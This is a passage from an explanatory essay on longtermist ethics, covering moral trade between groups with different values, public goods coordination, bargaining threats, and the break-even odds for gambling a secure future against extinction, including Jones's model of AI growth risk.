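Two groups with linear values gain much less from trade, because neither has any galaxies it can give up with little loss. Tomasik notes that if their aims are completely incompatible and neither minds risk, a guaranteed two-thirds share is worth the same as a two-thirds chance of winning everything. Compromise then benefits them only by avoiding the losses from a fight.

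Groups with different values can gain from trade if they need different materials. In Tomasik's example, one group wants to make paperclips and needs the iron and carbon in planets, while the other runs simulations of happy lives and needs the energy of stars, so they can trade planets for stars. The gain is limited if a group needs both kinds of resource or if most resources serve either purpose equally well.

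The other way to gain is through a hybrid good, a single use of resources that people with different values all rate highly. Forethought gives the example of hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom. They might agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

Suppose N linear groups have equal shares of resources and each considers the others' favourite uses worthless. Without trade, each group scores 1/N of the best possible value on its own view. If they all switch to a hybrid good that achieves a fraction h of the best possible value per star on every view, each scores h. The switch is worthwhile if h is above 1/N, but the future is mostly great on each view only if h is above 0.5. For example, ten groups with a hybrid good at 30% would triple their scores from 0.1 to 0.3 but still miss most of the possible value. Forethought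 points out that with two groups, even a perfect hybrid good can only double each score. A hundredfold gain would require a use of resources that is close to the best on about a hundred different views.

Uses of resources that serve several groups at once are unlikely if the best use on each view is very specific, as the argument from fat tails suggests. Groups with similar concerns may find it harder to agree than groups with different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods. No single act of worship can serve both gods, so each may gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

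### Nearby stars for some, distant galaxies for others

The 2025 proposal *Stratified Utopia* extends the easy case to a range of values, including different values held by one person. It separates mundane values, such as raising children and enjoying weekends, from exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values mostly concern what is close to us in space and time, so they would shape Earth and its surroundings, while exotic values would shape distant galaxies and the far future.

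The cosmos would then consist of layers around Earth. The innermost layer would resemble the present world without factory farming and extreme poverty. People further out would live for centuries or redesign their bodies, and simulated worlds would lie beyond them. The outermost layer might contain only matter arranged to fit whatever people's idealised values turned out to be, perhaps with no minds.

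One calculation supports this division. Suppose a group with mundane values and a group with exotic values each hold half of the nearby resources and half of the distant ones, and each values its preferred kind 100 times as much as the other kind. Each group then scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If they trade so that each holds all of its preferred kind, both score 100.

The proposal has a probability of about 5%, according to its author, who multiplies the probabilities of four premises.

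- Efficient allocation (75%): when different values concern different resources, each resource goes to whoever values it most.
- Value composition (50%): when people divide the cosmos, mundane and exotic values have comparable influence.
- Resource compatibility (45%): mundane and exotic values still concern different resources at that time.
- Persistence (30%): the division lasts.

These numbers are rough judgments, and the result depends on treating each one as the probability of a premise given the earlier ones. Groups' values can also be incompatible on Earth. However many distant galaxies each group received, there would still be a dispute between people who would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple on the Temple Mount and people who would mourn if rebuilding it destroyed the al-Aqsa Mosque.

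The proposal also leaves the hardest division unsolved. Mundane values take very few resources to satisfy, but people with different exotic values would still have to share the distant galaxies. If they form ten groups with linear values and nothing in common, each group scores about 0.1 by its own standard, even though the layered cosmos seems to give all of them a lot.

### Early and late bargains

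The timing of a bargain can matter as much as the number of groups. Forethought points out that people whose wants level off might be satisfied if they bargained now, because a few goods would give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and they may value any further resources linearly.

What a group keeps if talks fail can greatly change the outcome. Suppose the satiable group in the first bargain also values galaxies linearly, but so weakly that owning all 20 billion would add only 0.01 to its value. If it bargains before it has anything, it still settles for about 24 galaxies. If it already has 24 galaxies and keeps them even if the talks fail, it can gain only the linear part by bargaining. The Nash solution then splits the remaining galaxies equally, because multiplying one side's gains by 0.01 doesn't change which split gives the greatest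 product of the two groups' gains. The linear group's score falls from almost 1 to 0.5.

Distance is another reason to bargain early. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across. Messages from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and decisions would take just as long to travel back. Nobody at the centre could easily check whether a distant galaxy was keeping its side of a deal, so he thinks the best time to divide the cosmos is before anyone sends out the first probes. Each group could receive its own region, or every probe could carry the same agreed compromise. The second plan would stop groups from cheating by settling more than their share. Either plan would have to last for billions of years, even as values changed.

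Early bargaining can also make agreement easier because people don't yet know what they will want after long reflection. Forethought suggests that they might accept a widely endorsed process of reflection now and refuse it once they know how it would affect them. But by bargaining early, people might give away resources they would later want very much.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Linear groups can gain far more from trade if their members share some goals, because they can then pay together for moral public goods, such as relieving poverty or ending factory farming. Each person may value such a good too little to pay for it alone, but would gladly contribute if everyone else did.

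Forethought's model has 10 billion people, $100 trillion in total wealth and three kinds of spending. Basics are things like food and shelter, which bring diminishing returns. Self-sims are simulations of oneself, or anything else that nobody else values. Consensium is whatever best serves the values that everyone shares. Each person's utility is:

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^-12)g

Here x and y are the dollars that person spends on basics and self-sims, and g is the total that everyone spends on consensium.

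In this formula, as wealth grows, spending shifts towards the wants that level off most slowly. An extra dollar on basics adds 1/(2√x), where x is the amount already spent on them. Once x passes $400, that is less than the 0.025 added by a dollar spent on self-sims. Every further dollar goes to self-sims, so someone with $500 spends a fifth of it on them and someone with $10,000 spends 96%. The wants that level off most slowly need not be altruistic, and in this model they are selfish.

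| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler owns everything | $400 | $100 trillion less $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar that one person spends alone on consensium adds only 5 × 10^-12 to that person's utility. If everyone agrees to match it, their dollars together buy $10 billion of consensium and add 0.05 to each person's utility. That is twice as much as a dollar spent on self-sims adds, and more than another dollar of basics adds once each person has spent $100 on them. The agreement raises each person's utility from 260 to 505.

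The result depends on a sharp threshold in the number of people who agree. Each person values self-sims five billion times as much as consensium, so an agreement among four billion people would fund no consensium. Forethought thinks ratios of thousands or millions are quite plausible and ratios of billions somewhat plausible. It concludes that spreading power widely could be very valuable if people can also coordinate.

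On a linear view, the value of the coordinated future depends on what consensium turns out to be. If it is half as efficient as the best use of resources, and basics are worth nothing by comparison, the future scores 0.495. People might instead agree on something worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment for wrongdoers. They may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as consensium. To them, an agreement with a billion nationalists is worth ten times as much as one with all 10 billion people.

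### When coordination changes nothing

In the model, coordination works by making consensium cheaper. It therefore fails if people spend a fixed share of their budget on shared goals whatever the price, as Forethought thinks they usually do today. With fixed shares, total spending on shared goals is also the same whether one ruler or 10 billion people own the wealth.

When both private and shared spending have diminishing returns, spreading wealth among many people can raise or lower spending on shared goals, depending on whether they coordinate. Suppose 10,000 people with equal wealth each have utility √x + 0.1√g, where x is their own private spending and g is total spending on shared goals. Acting separately, they spend about one millionth of their combined wealth on shared goals. A single ruler with the same preferences and all the wealth would spend 1%, because private spending reaches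 diminishing returns sooner for one person than for 10,000. If the 10,000 act together, they spend 99%.

With some satiable preferences, a single ruler spends the most on shared goals. Suppose each person wants exactly one unit of private goods, which they value at 1, and values each unit spent on shared goals at 0.05. If ten people agree to match each other's contributions, each person's unit puts ten units toward shared goals, which that person values at 0.5. This is less than the value of their own private unit, so each buys that first. With a combined wealth of 100 units, the group spends 90 on shared goals, while a ruler with the same wealth would spend 99. The difference matters less as wealth grows. With a million units, the group would spend 999,990 and the ruler 999,999.

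Even when everyone would gain from coordinating, each person has a reason not to contribute. In the 10-billion-person model, someone who secretly kept their whole budget while everyone else contributed would have a utility of about 755 instead of 505. One solution is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but a single refusal would block it. If the contract needs only 90% of people to sign, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. Advanced technology could make this worse, because people might alter their own minds to stop caring about consensium and so avoid being asked to contribute.

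Forethought therefore thinks that government taxation is currently the best approach. A drawback is that taxes make people pay for things they do not value. The same essay also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that a person's choice is evidence of what similar people in unreachable parts of the universe will choose. Someone who reasons this way has no reason to refuse to pay in the hope that others will, because refusing is evidence that they will refuse too. Even a sole ruler would then have a reason to fund consensium. But this reasoning motivates only people who accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that many others decide as they do.

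### Threats

Bargaining allows threats as well as moral trades, in which each side offers something the other wants. A group makes a threat by committing to do something the other side thinks is terrible unless it gets concessions. Whether or not it gives in, the threatened group usually ends up worse off than if the other side had never existed. Unbreakable contracts would make trades more reliable, but they might also make threats more credible.

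Even if people rarely carry out threats, the harm could be large. Forethought considers a future in which 1% of all resources go to the worst things that threats could bring about. If goods and bads weigh the same, the value of the future falls by at most two percentage points, one for the good those resources could have done and one for the harm. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the harm outweighs all the good and the future is worse than extinction. If goods and bads count separately and both have low limits, using one star out of 10^22 for bad things is enough to halve the future's value.

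Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources by giving in. Forethought notes that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because discussing threats may make them more likely. Forethought is also unsure whether groups with different values could agree on a legal system that reliably prevents threats.

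In the same essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill assess how likely trade is to lead to a mostly-great future under different views of value. The table gives their conclusions for when a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, and for when people prevent threats.

| View of value | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, joint aggregation, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
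| Upper limit, joint aggregation, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Upper limit, separate aggregation | Unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or less | Within reach |
| Linear, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other groups want compatible things | Unlikely |
| Linear, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The conclusion about joint aggregation holds only if bads are weighted very heavily, the limit on value is high, or threats take up much more than 1% of resources. If threats take 1% of all stars, goods still exceed bads as long as bads have less than 99 times the weight of goods. With a weight of ten and a low limit, the surplus of goods would be large enough for the future to score almost 1.

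The verdict on separate aggregation may be too optimistic even when nobody makes threats, because a few star systems of ordinary cruelty or neglect would do as much damage as threats. Trade could cheaply prevent some of this suffering, unless the groups causing it refused to trade. For instance, if most people cared little about digital beings, the minority who cared could pay the majority to treat those beings well.

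Trade also requires that people with the correct view have some power and the freedom to act on that view. If a few people control everything, it might be that none of them holds it. Forethought adds that a majority could ban things that only a minority values highly, just as many rich countries ban psychedelic drugs.

### Who ends up with most of the galaxies

If satiable groups accept little in exchange for their resources, groups with linear wants will own nearly everything. Forethought expects this outcome, partly because the two kinds of group treat risk differently. Suppose there is an even chance that aliens have already taken a distant region. A linear group would give up one safe galaxy near Earth for a claim on three galaxies there, while a satiable group would rather have the safe one. After enough of these trades, satiable groups hold a small, secure territory and linear groups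 hold the distant galaxies, even if linear groups make up only 1% of the population.

That outcome is close to the best possible for the satiable groups. On a linear view, its value depends on which linear groups buy the galaxies, and many may want them for selfish reasons. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would control about 1% of what linear groups own. Even if they all agreed on the correct view, the future would score about 0.01 on it without further gains from trade. For the score to pass 0.5, more than one person in 20 would have to be an altruist.

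Giving up vast resources for little in return is also risky for people who may change their minds. A group that trades ten billion galaxies for a safe home near Earth may later discover wants that emerge only with great wealth. Tomasik compares the choice to that of founders deciding whether to sell their company. Refusing can turn out badly too, as when Groupon rejected a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Satiable groups could hedge by keeping 1% of the galaxies, about 200 million, in case they later want them. Linear groups would lose at most 1% of the value they hoped for.

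## Securing a decent future or gambling for the best one

Groups with different values can share the future when each owns separate galaxies. But some choices put all the galaxies at stake at once, and people must then decide whether to secure a decent future or risk it for a better one. The odds in these choices need not be tiny.

### The break-even chance

Suppose one option guarantees a decent future, and the other has a chance p of something better and otherwise ends in extinction. Extinction is worth 0, so the gamble is worth p × V(best), where "best" is the better future on offer. The gamble is the better option when p is above the break-even chance:

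p* = V(decent) / V(best)

One of MacAskill's examples is a gamble with a 10% chance of a society 20 times the size of Common-sense utopia. The table gives the break-even chance for several value functions of r, the number of stars in good use, counting the utopia as one star. The last column shows how large the prize must be for a 10% chance of it to match the utopia.

| Value of r stars | Break-even chance for a 20-fold prize | Prize that breaks even at 10% |
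|---|---|---|
| r | 5% | 10 utopias |
| √r | 22% | 100 utopias |
| ln(1+r) | 23% | 1,023 utopias |
| 1 − 2^(−r) | 50% | none |
| 1 − 2^(−r/1000) | 5% | 10 utopias |

Someone whose value function is the square root or the logarithm should also refuse the 10% gamble, even though neither function has an upper limit. The last row shows that having a limit doesn't guarantee refusal. Someone with a function of that form should gamble if it takes more than about eight stars to get halfway to the limit.

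Whether a value function has a limit matters when the prize can keep growing. With the square root, a 10% chance is worth taking once the prize exceeds 100 utopias. With 1 − 2^(−r), no prize is large enough. But only 10^22 stars are within reach, and some functions without a limit grow too slowly to justify a 10% chance at all of them. With ln(1 + ln(1+r)), for example, the chance of winning every reachable star would have to be above 13%.

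Forethought reports the stronger intuition that no possible future is good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction when the alternative is a guaranteed Common-sense utopia. The logarithm is consistent with this within the reachable universe, because using every star is worth only 73 times as much as the utopia. Only an upper limit on value would justify the claim about every possible future.

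The formula applies when the decent future is certain and final, but in practice it may be neither. If people who refuse the gamble have only a 40% chance of reaching the utopia, the break-even chance under logarithmic value falls from 23% to 9%, and the 10% gamble becomes the better option. A secure utopia might also grow later without risking extinction, which counts against the gamble. If it has more than about a 5.3% chance of becoming 20 times as large, even someone with linear values should keep it. A linear view therefore favours the gamble only if people can't first secure the utopia and then look for a safer way to expand.

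### Maximising the chance of an acceptable future

If every decent future were worth nearly as much as the best one, the break-even chance would always be close to 1. There would then be little to gain by gambling, and the best policy would be to make some decent future as likely as possible. Under Bostrom's similar maxipok rule, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

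Under this definition, whether an outcome is acceptable depends on how value grows with size. If value is linear, a Common-sense utopia that could never leave the solar system would have lost almost all its potential. It would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, and Maxipok would imply gambling it for a chance at a larger future. If value has a low upper limit, the same utopia is an acceptable outcome, and Maxipok would imply keeping it.

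MacAskill and Guive Assadi, writing for Forethought in January 2026, argue against the rule by dividing an action's effect into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript b marks what happens if someone wastes the time or money they control, and x marks what happens if they take action x. With a catastrophe worth roughly 0, the gain from x is:

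(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the value of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value of improving the futures in which people avoid it. Maxipok is a good guide only if actions that do nearly as much good as possible get nearly all their value from the first term. That would be true if Dichotomy were true and no action could make a future fall between nearly worthless and very good.

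Their main example is a choice about whether to form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using advanced bioweapons. The government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. The first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the government does more harm than good, yet maxipok recommends it.

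The example assumes that the worse society loses 5% of value, but how much it would lose depends on the value function. Suppose the government made life around each of 10^22 stars 5% less good. The loss would be 5% with a linear function and 2.5% with a square-root function, both more than the 1% risk. It would be 0.1% with a logarithmic function and almost nothing with 1 − 2^(−r), so people who use either of those two functions should form the government.

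A low limit on value would support Dichotomy only if it fell within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough that most surviving civilisations would get close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already, because otherwise survival would add little value.

Dichotomy would also hold if any sufficiently good civilisation improved until it was nearly ideal. Forethought's counterexample is an immortal dictator with permanent control of the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments because he doesn't want to change his mind.

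Some readers of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it criticized too strong a claim. One pointed out that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so critics should compare how often it gives good advice with how often other rules do. This reader also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes that make the future predictably worse might cut its value by more than 90% and so count as existential catastrophes. Another reader said that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

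These are good reasons to keep the rule for some purposes. The weaker Dichotomy still leaves out cases such as the world government, and it is a guess about which permanent changes are likely.

Another defence of the rule is that only a catastrophe has lasting effects, because history eventually erases every other change. Forethought replies that this would support a narrower aim, maximising the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives. That aim would be met even if AI systems replaced humanity and built a civilisation. Forethought also thinks people or AI systems are at least as likely to make some institutions or values permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

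### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) gives an economic model of the same kind of gamble, with richer lives as the prize. He supposes that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. Americans each consume about $40,000 a year and, judging by what they pay to reduce small risks of death, value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much. Another year of AI therefore has an expected loss of 6% of annual consumption (1% of six years' worth) and a gain of 10%. As people get richer, they value a year of life at a larger multiple of consumption, and they should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten.

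How soon that happens depends on η, their relative risk aversion. If η is 1, so that utility has no limit, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, with a 4% risk. These results depend heavily on the annual risk, which Jones calls "completely made up". At 2% a year, the initial cost is 12%, so people should not start if η is 1 or higher.

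Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking for a permanent improvement. The table gives the results when AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, when it immediately makes consumption infinite, and when it does that and halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. In every row, utility today is 6 and death is worth 0.

| η | Highest possible utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
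|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The fourth column follows from the break-even formula. With η at 2, infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, so the chance of success must be above 6/7 and the risk below 14%. This assumes consumption would otherwise stay at its present level. Ordinary growth would bring people close to the limit anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

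Jones concludes that how much risk is worth taking depends critically on whether utility has a limit, but the size of the limit also matters. In the first row of his table, where η is 1.01, utility is limited to almost 18 times its present level, and a 93% risk of extinction is still worth taking.

### Concavity in a life and concavity in a future

Jones's limit applies to how much utility one person can get from consumption at one time. His measure of social welfare adds up utility across everyone alive, so it is still linear in the number of people. Population size cancels out of his first calculation because a larger population increases the gains from growth and the losses from extinction in the same proportion.

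A lower death rate makes so much difference in the last column because longer lives add years that each have their full value, while extra consumption adds less and less to years people already have. If the number of births stays the same, doubling the length of life doubles the population. Jones shows that a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this, which is also the break-even chance for a prize twice as large when value is linear.

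The same planner, with η at 3, would refuse a 3% risk of extinction for infinite consumption, but would accept a 90% risk of extinction for a chance of 20 times as many people living equally well. So evidence that people soon have enough for themselves doesn't show that a modest future has most of the value available. In Jones's model, people can't use extra wealth to create more lives. If they could, capping each person's utility would do little to limit the value of growth.

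In Jones's model, giving the distant future more weight lowers the risk worth taking for higher consumption but raises the risk worth taking for longer lives. With η at 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more of the future then counts and ordinary growth would already make most of it rich. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

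Jones notes that his planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people feel the two are different. They do differ if value is a concave function of the whole future. With the function 1 − 2^(−r), permanently shrinking Common-sense utopia by a tenth lowers its value by 7%, while a 10% risk of extinction lowers its expected value by 10%. On a linear view, the two losses are equal if the population never recovers. If it does recover, the risk of extinction is far worse on both views.

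### Spreading the bet

A civilisation could split into independent parts instead of risking everything on one outcome. Suppose 50 equal regions settle different galaxies, and each has a 10% chance of becoming an excellent society and a 90% chance of producing nothing of value. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. The table compares the expected value of this arrangement with that of a single civilisation that has a 10% chance of making every region excellent. Using every reachable star well has a value of 1.

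| Value function | One shared outcome | 50 independent regions |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| √r | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| ln(1+r) | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1 − 2^(−r) | 0.10 | 0.995 |

If value has a low upper limit, one successful region provides nearly all the value possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe this as "getting things right rarely, but enough". People who measure value logarithmically also get most of this benefit, so it doesn't depend on value having a limit.

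On the linear view, splitting up changes the spread of results but not the average. The single civilisation has a 10% chance of a perfect score, while the 50 regions will almost certainly score near 0.1 overall, with about a 1 in ten trillion chance of scoring above 0.5. Splitting up therefore makes a mostly-great future nearly certain on the bounded view and nearly impossible on the linear one, yet someone with linear values has no reason to prefer either option.

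The benefit depends on whether the regions are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that people everywhere share some mistake that makes success impossible, such as a false belief about which beings matter. If they do not, each region has a 20% chance of success. Each still succeeds 10% of the time overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 50%. Regions founded by a single group, with the same institutions and AI advisers, might fail together, so a person with a low limit has reason to want founders with different values. Extinction before the regions separate would also prevent success in all of them.

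One reader of *Against Maxipok* defends Maxipok by arguing that if a vast number of groups divide the cosmos, their differences will average out. The total value would then be hard to influence, so the main priority would be to survive until the division. Forethought's reply to this kind of argument is that people might slightly increase the share of groups with better values.

How much that would achieve depends on the view. On the linear view, raising each region's chance of success from 10% to 11% increases the expected value by a tenth, as much as raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 88%. On 1 − 2^(−r), the same change adds only as much as raising survival from 80% to about 80.2%. The reader is therefore nearly right about views with a low limit, as long as no region does harm.

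More regions also mean more chances for something terrible to happen. Suppose each region has a 2% chance of being as bad as an excellent region is good. With 50 regions, the chance of at least one terrible region is 64%. If goods and bads count separately, with the same low limit on each, the expected score is about 0.36, compared with 0.08 from one shared outcome. The score would be highest, at 0.55, with about 20 regions. With 500, both an excellent and a terrible region would be almost certain, and the score would be close to 0.

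Diversification works better under joint aggregation, which subtracts bads before applying the limit. With 50 regions, excellent regions outnumber terrible ones in about 94% of cases, and this share rises as the number of regions grows. Deciding how far to split a civilisation therefore requires a view on how bads add up as well as on the limit on goods.

### When failure can be worse than extinction

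The break-even chance also rises if a failed gamble could produce something worse than extinction. If failure always has the value −L, the formula becomes:

p* = (V(decent) + L) / (V(best) + L)

On a linear view, the 20-fold gamble is worth taking at a 10% chance of success if failure means extinction, because the break-even chance is 5%. If failure instead meant a society as large as Common-sense utopia and twice as bad as the utopia is good, the break-even chance would rise to about 14%, and the gamble would no longer be worth taking.

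Even if only some failures are terrible, they can make the gamble worse than a guaranteed utopia. Suppose the gamble has a 10% chance of 20 utopias' worth of good and a chance q of 20 utopias' worth of bad, with extinction otherwise. On the linear view, it is better than the utopia only if q is below 5%. If bads have four times the weight of goods, q must be below 1.25%. So a person with linear values who would accept a high risk of extinction may still have to be cautious about expansion.

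Forethought uses a gamble between bad futures to test whether badness has a limit. In it, the solar system is certain to fill with beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering, unless people build a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly first or make this future ten times as large. If suffering counts in proportion to its amount, building the technology is better only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. Forethought puts the threshold at below 10%, but that is the threshold for the chance of the larger hell. If the function for bads mirrors 1 − 2^(−r), the chance of a painless end has to be only about 50%, which is another example of the recklessness that a limit on bads permits.

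Joint aggregation with a low limit on goods and none on bads, which can make extinction better than survival, also gives people a strong reason not to expand. A guaranteed Common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and expansion could add at most 0.5, while each star of net misery subtracts 0.693. If expansion has a chance of more than about 7 in 10^23 of filling every reachable star with misery, the guaranteed utopia is better. A society that could never leave the solar system could do at most one star's worth of harm, so it would be better than extinction unless its chance of doing that much harm was above 42%.

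A reader of *Against Maxipok* doubts that very bad futures are likely. The reader argues that if a life is bad when the person living it would rather die, and people in the future are free to end their lives, few lives would be worse than nothing, except where groups create suffering to threaten altruists. The argument also doesn't cover animals, or digital minds that belong to someone else and can't switch themselves off, and those might be most of the beings in a large future. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, a gamble on expansion would be acceptable only if people could rule out such cases almost completely, across every star they settled.
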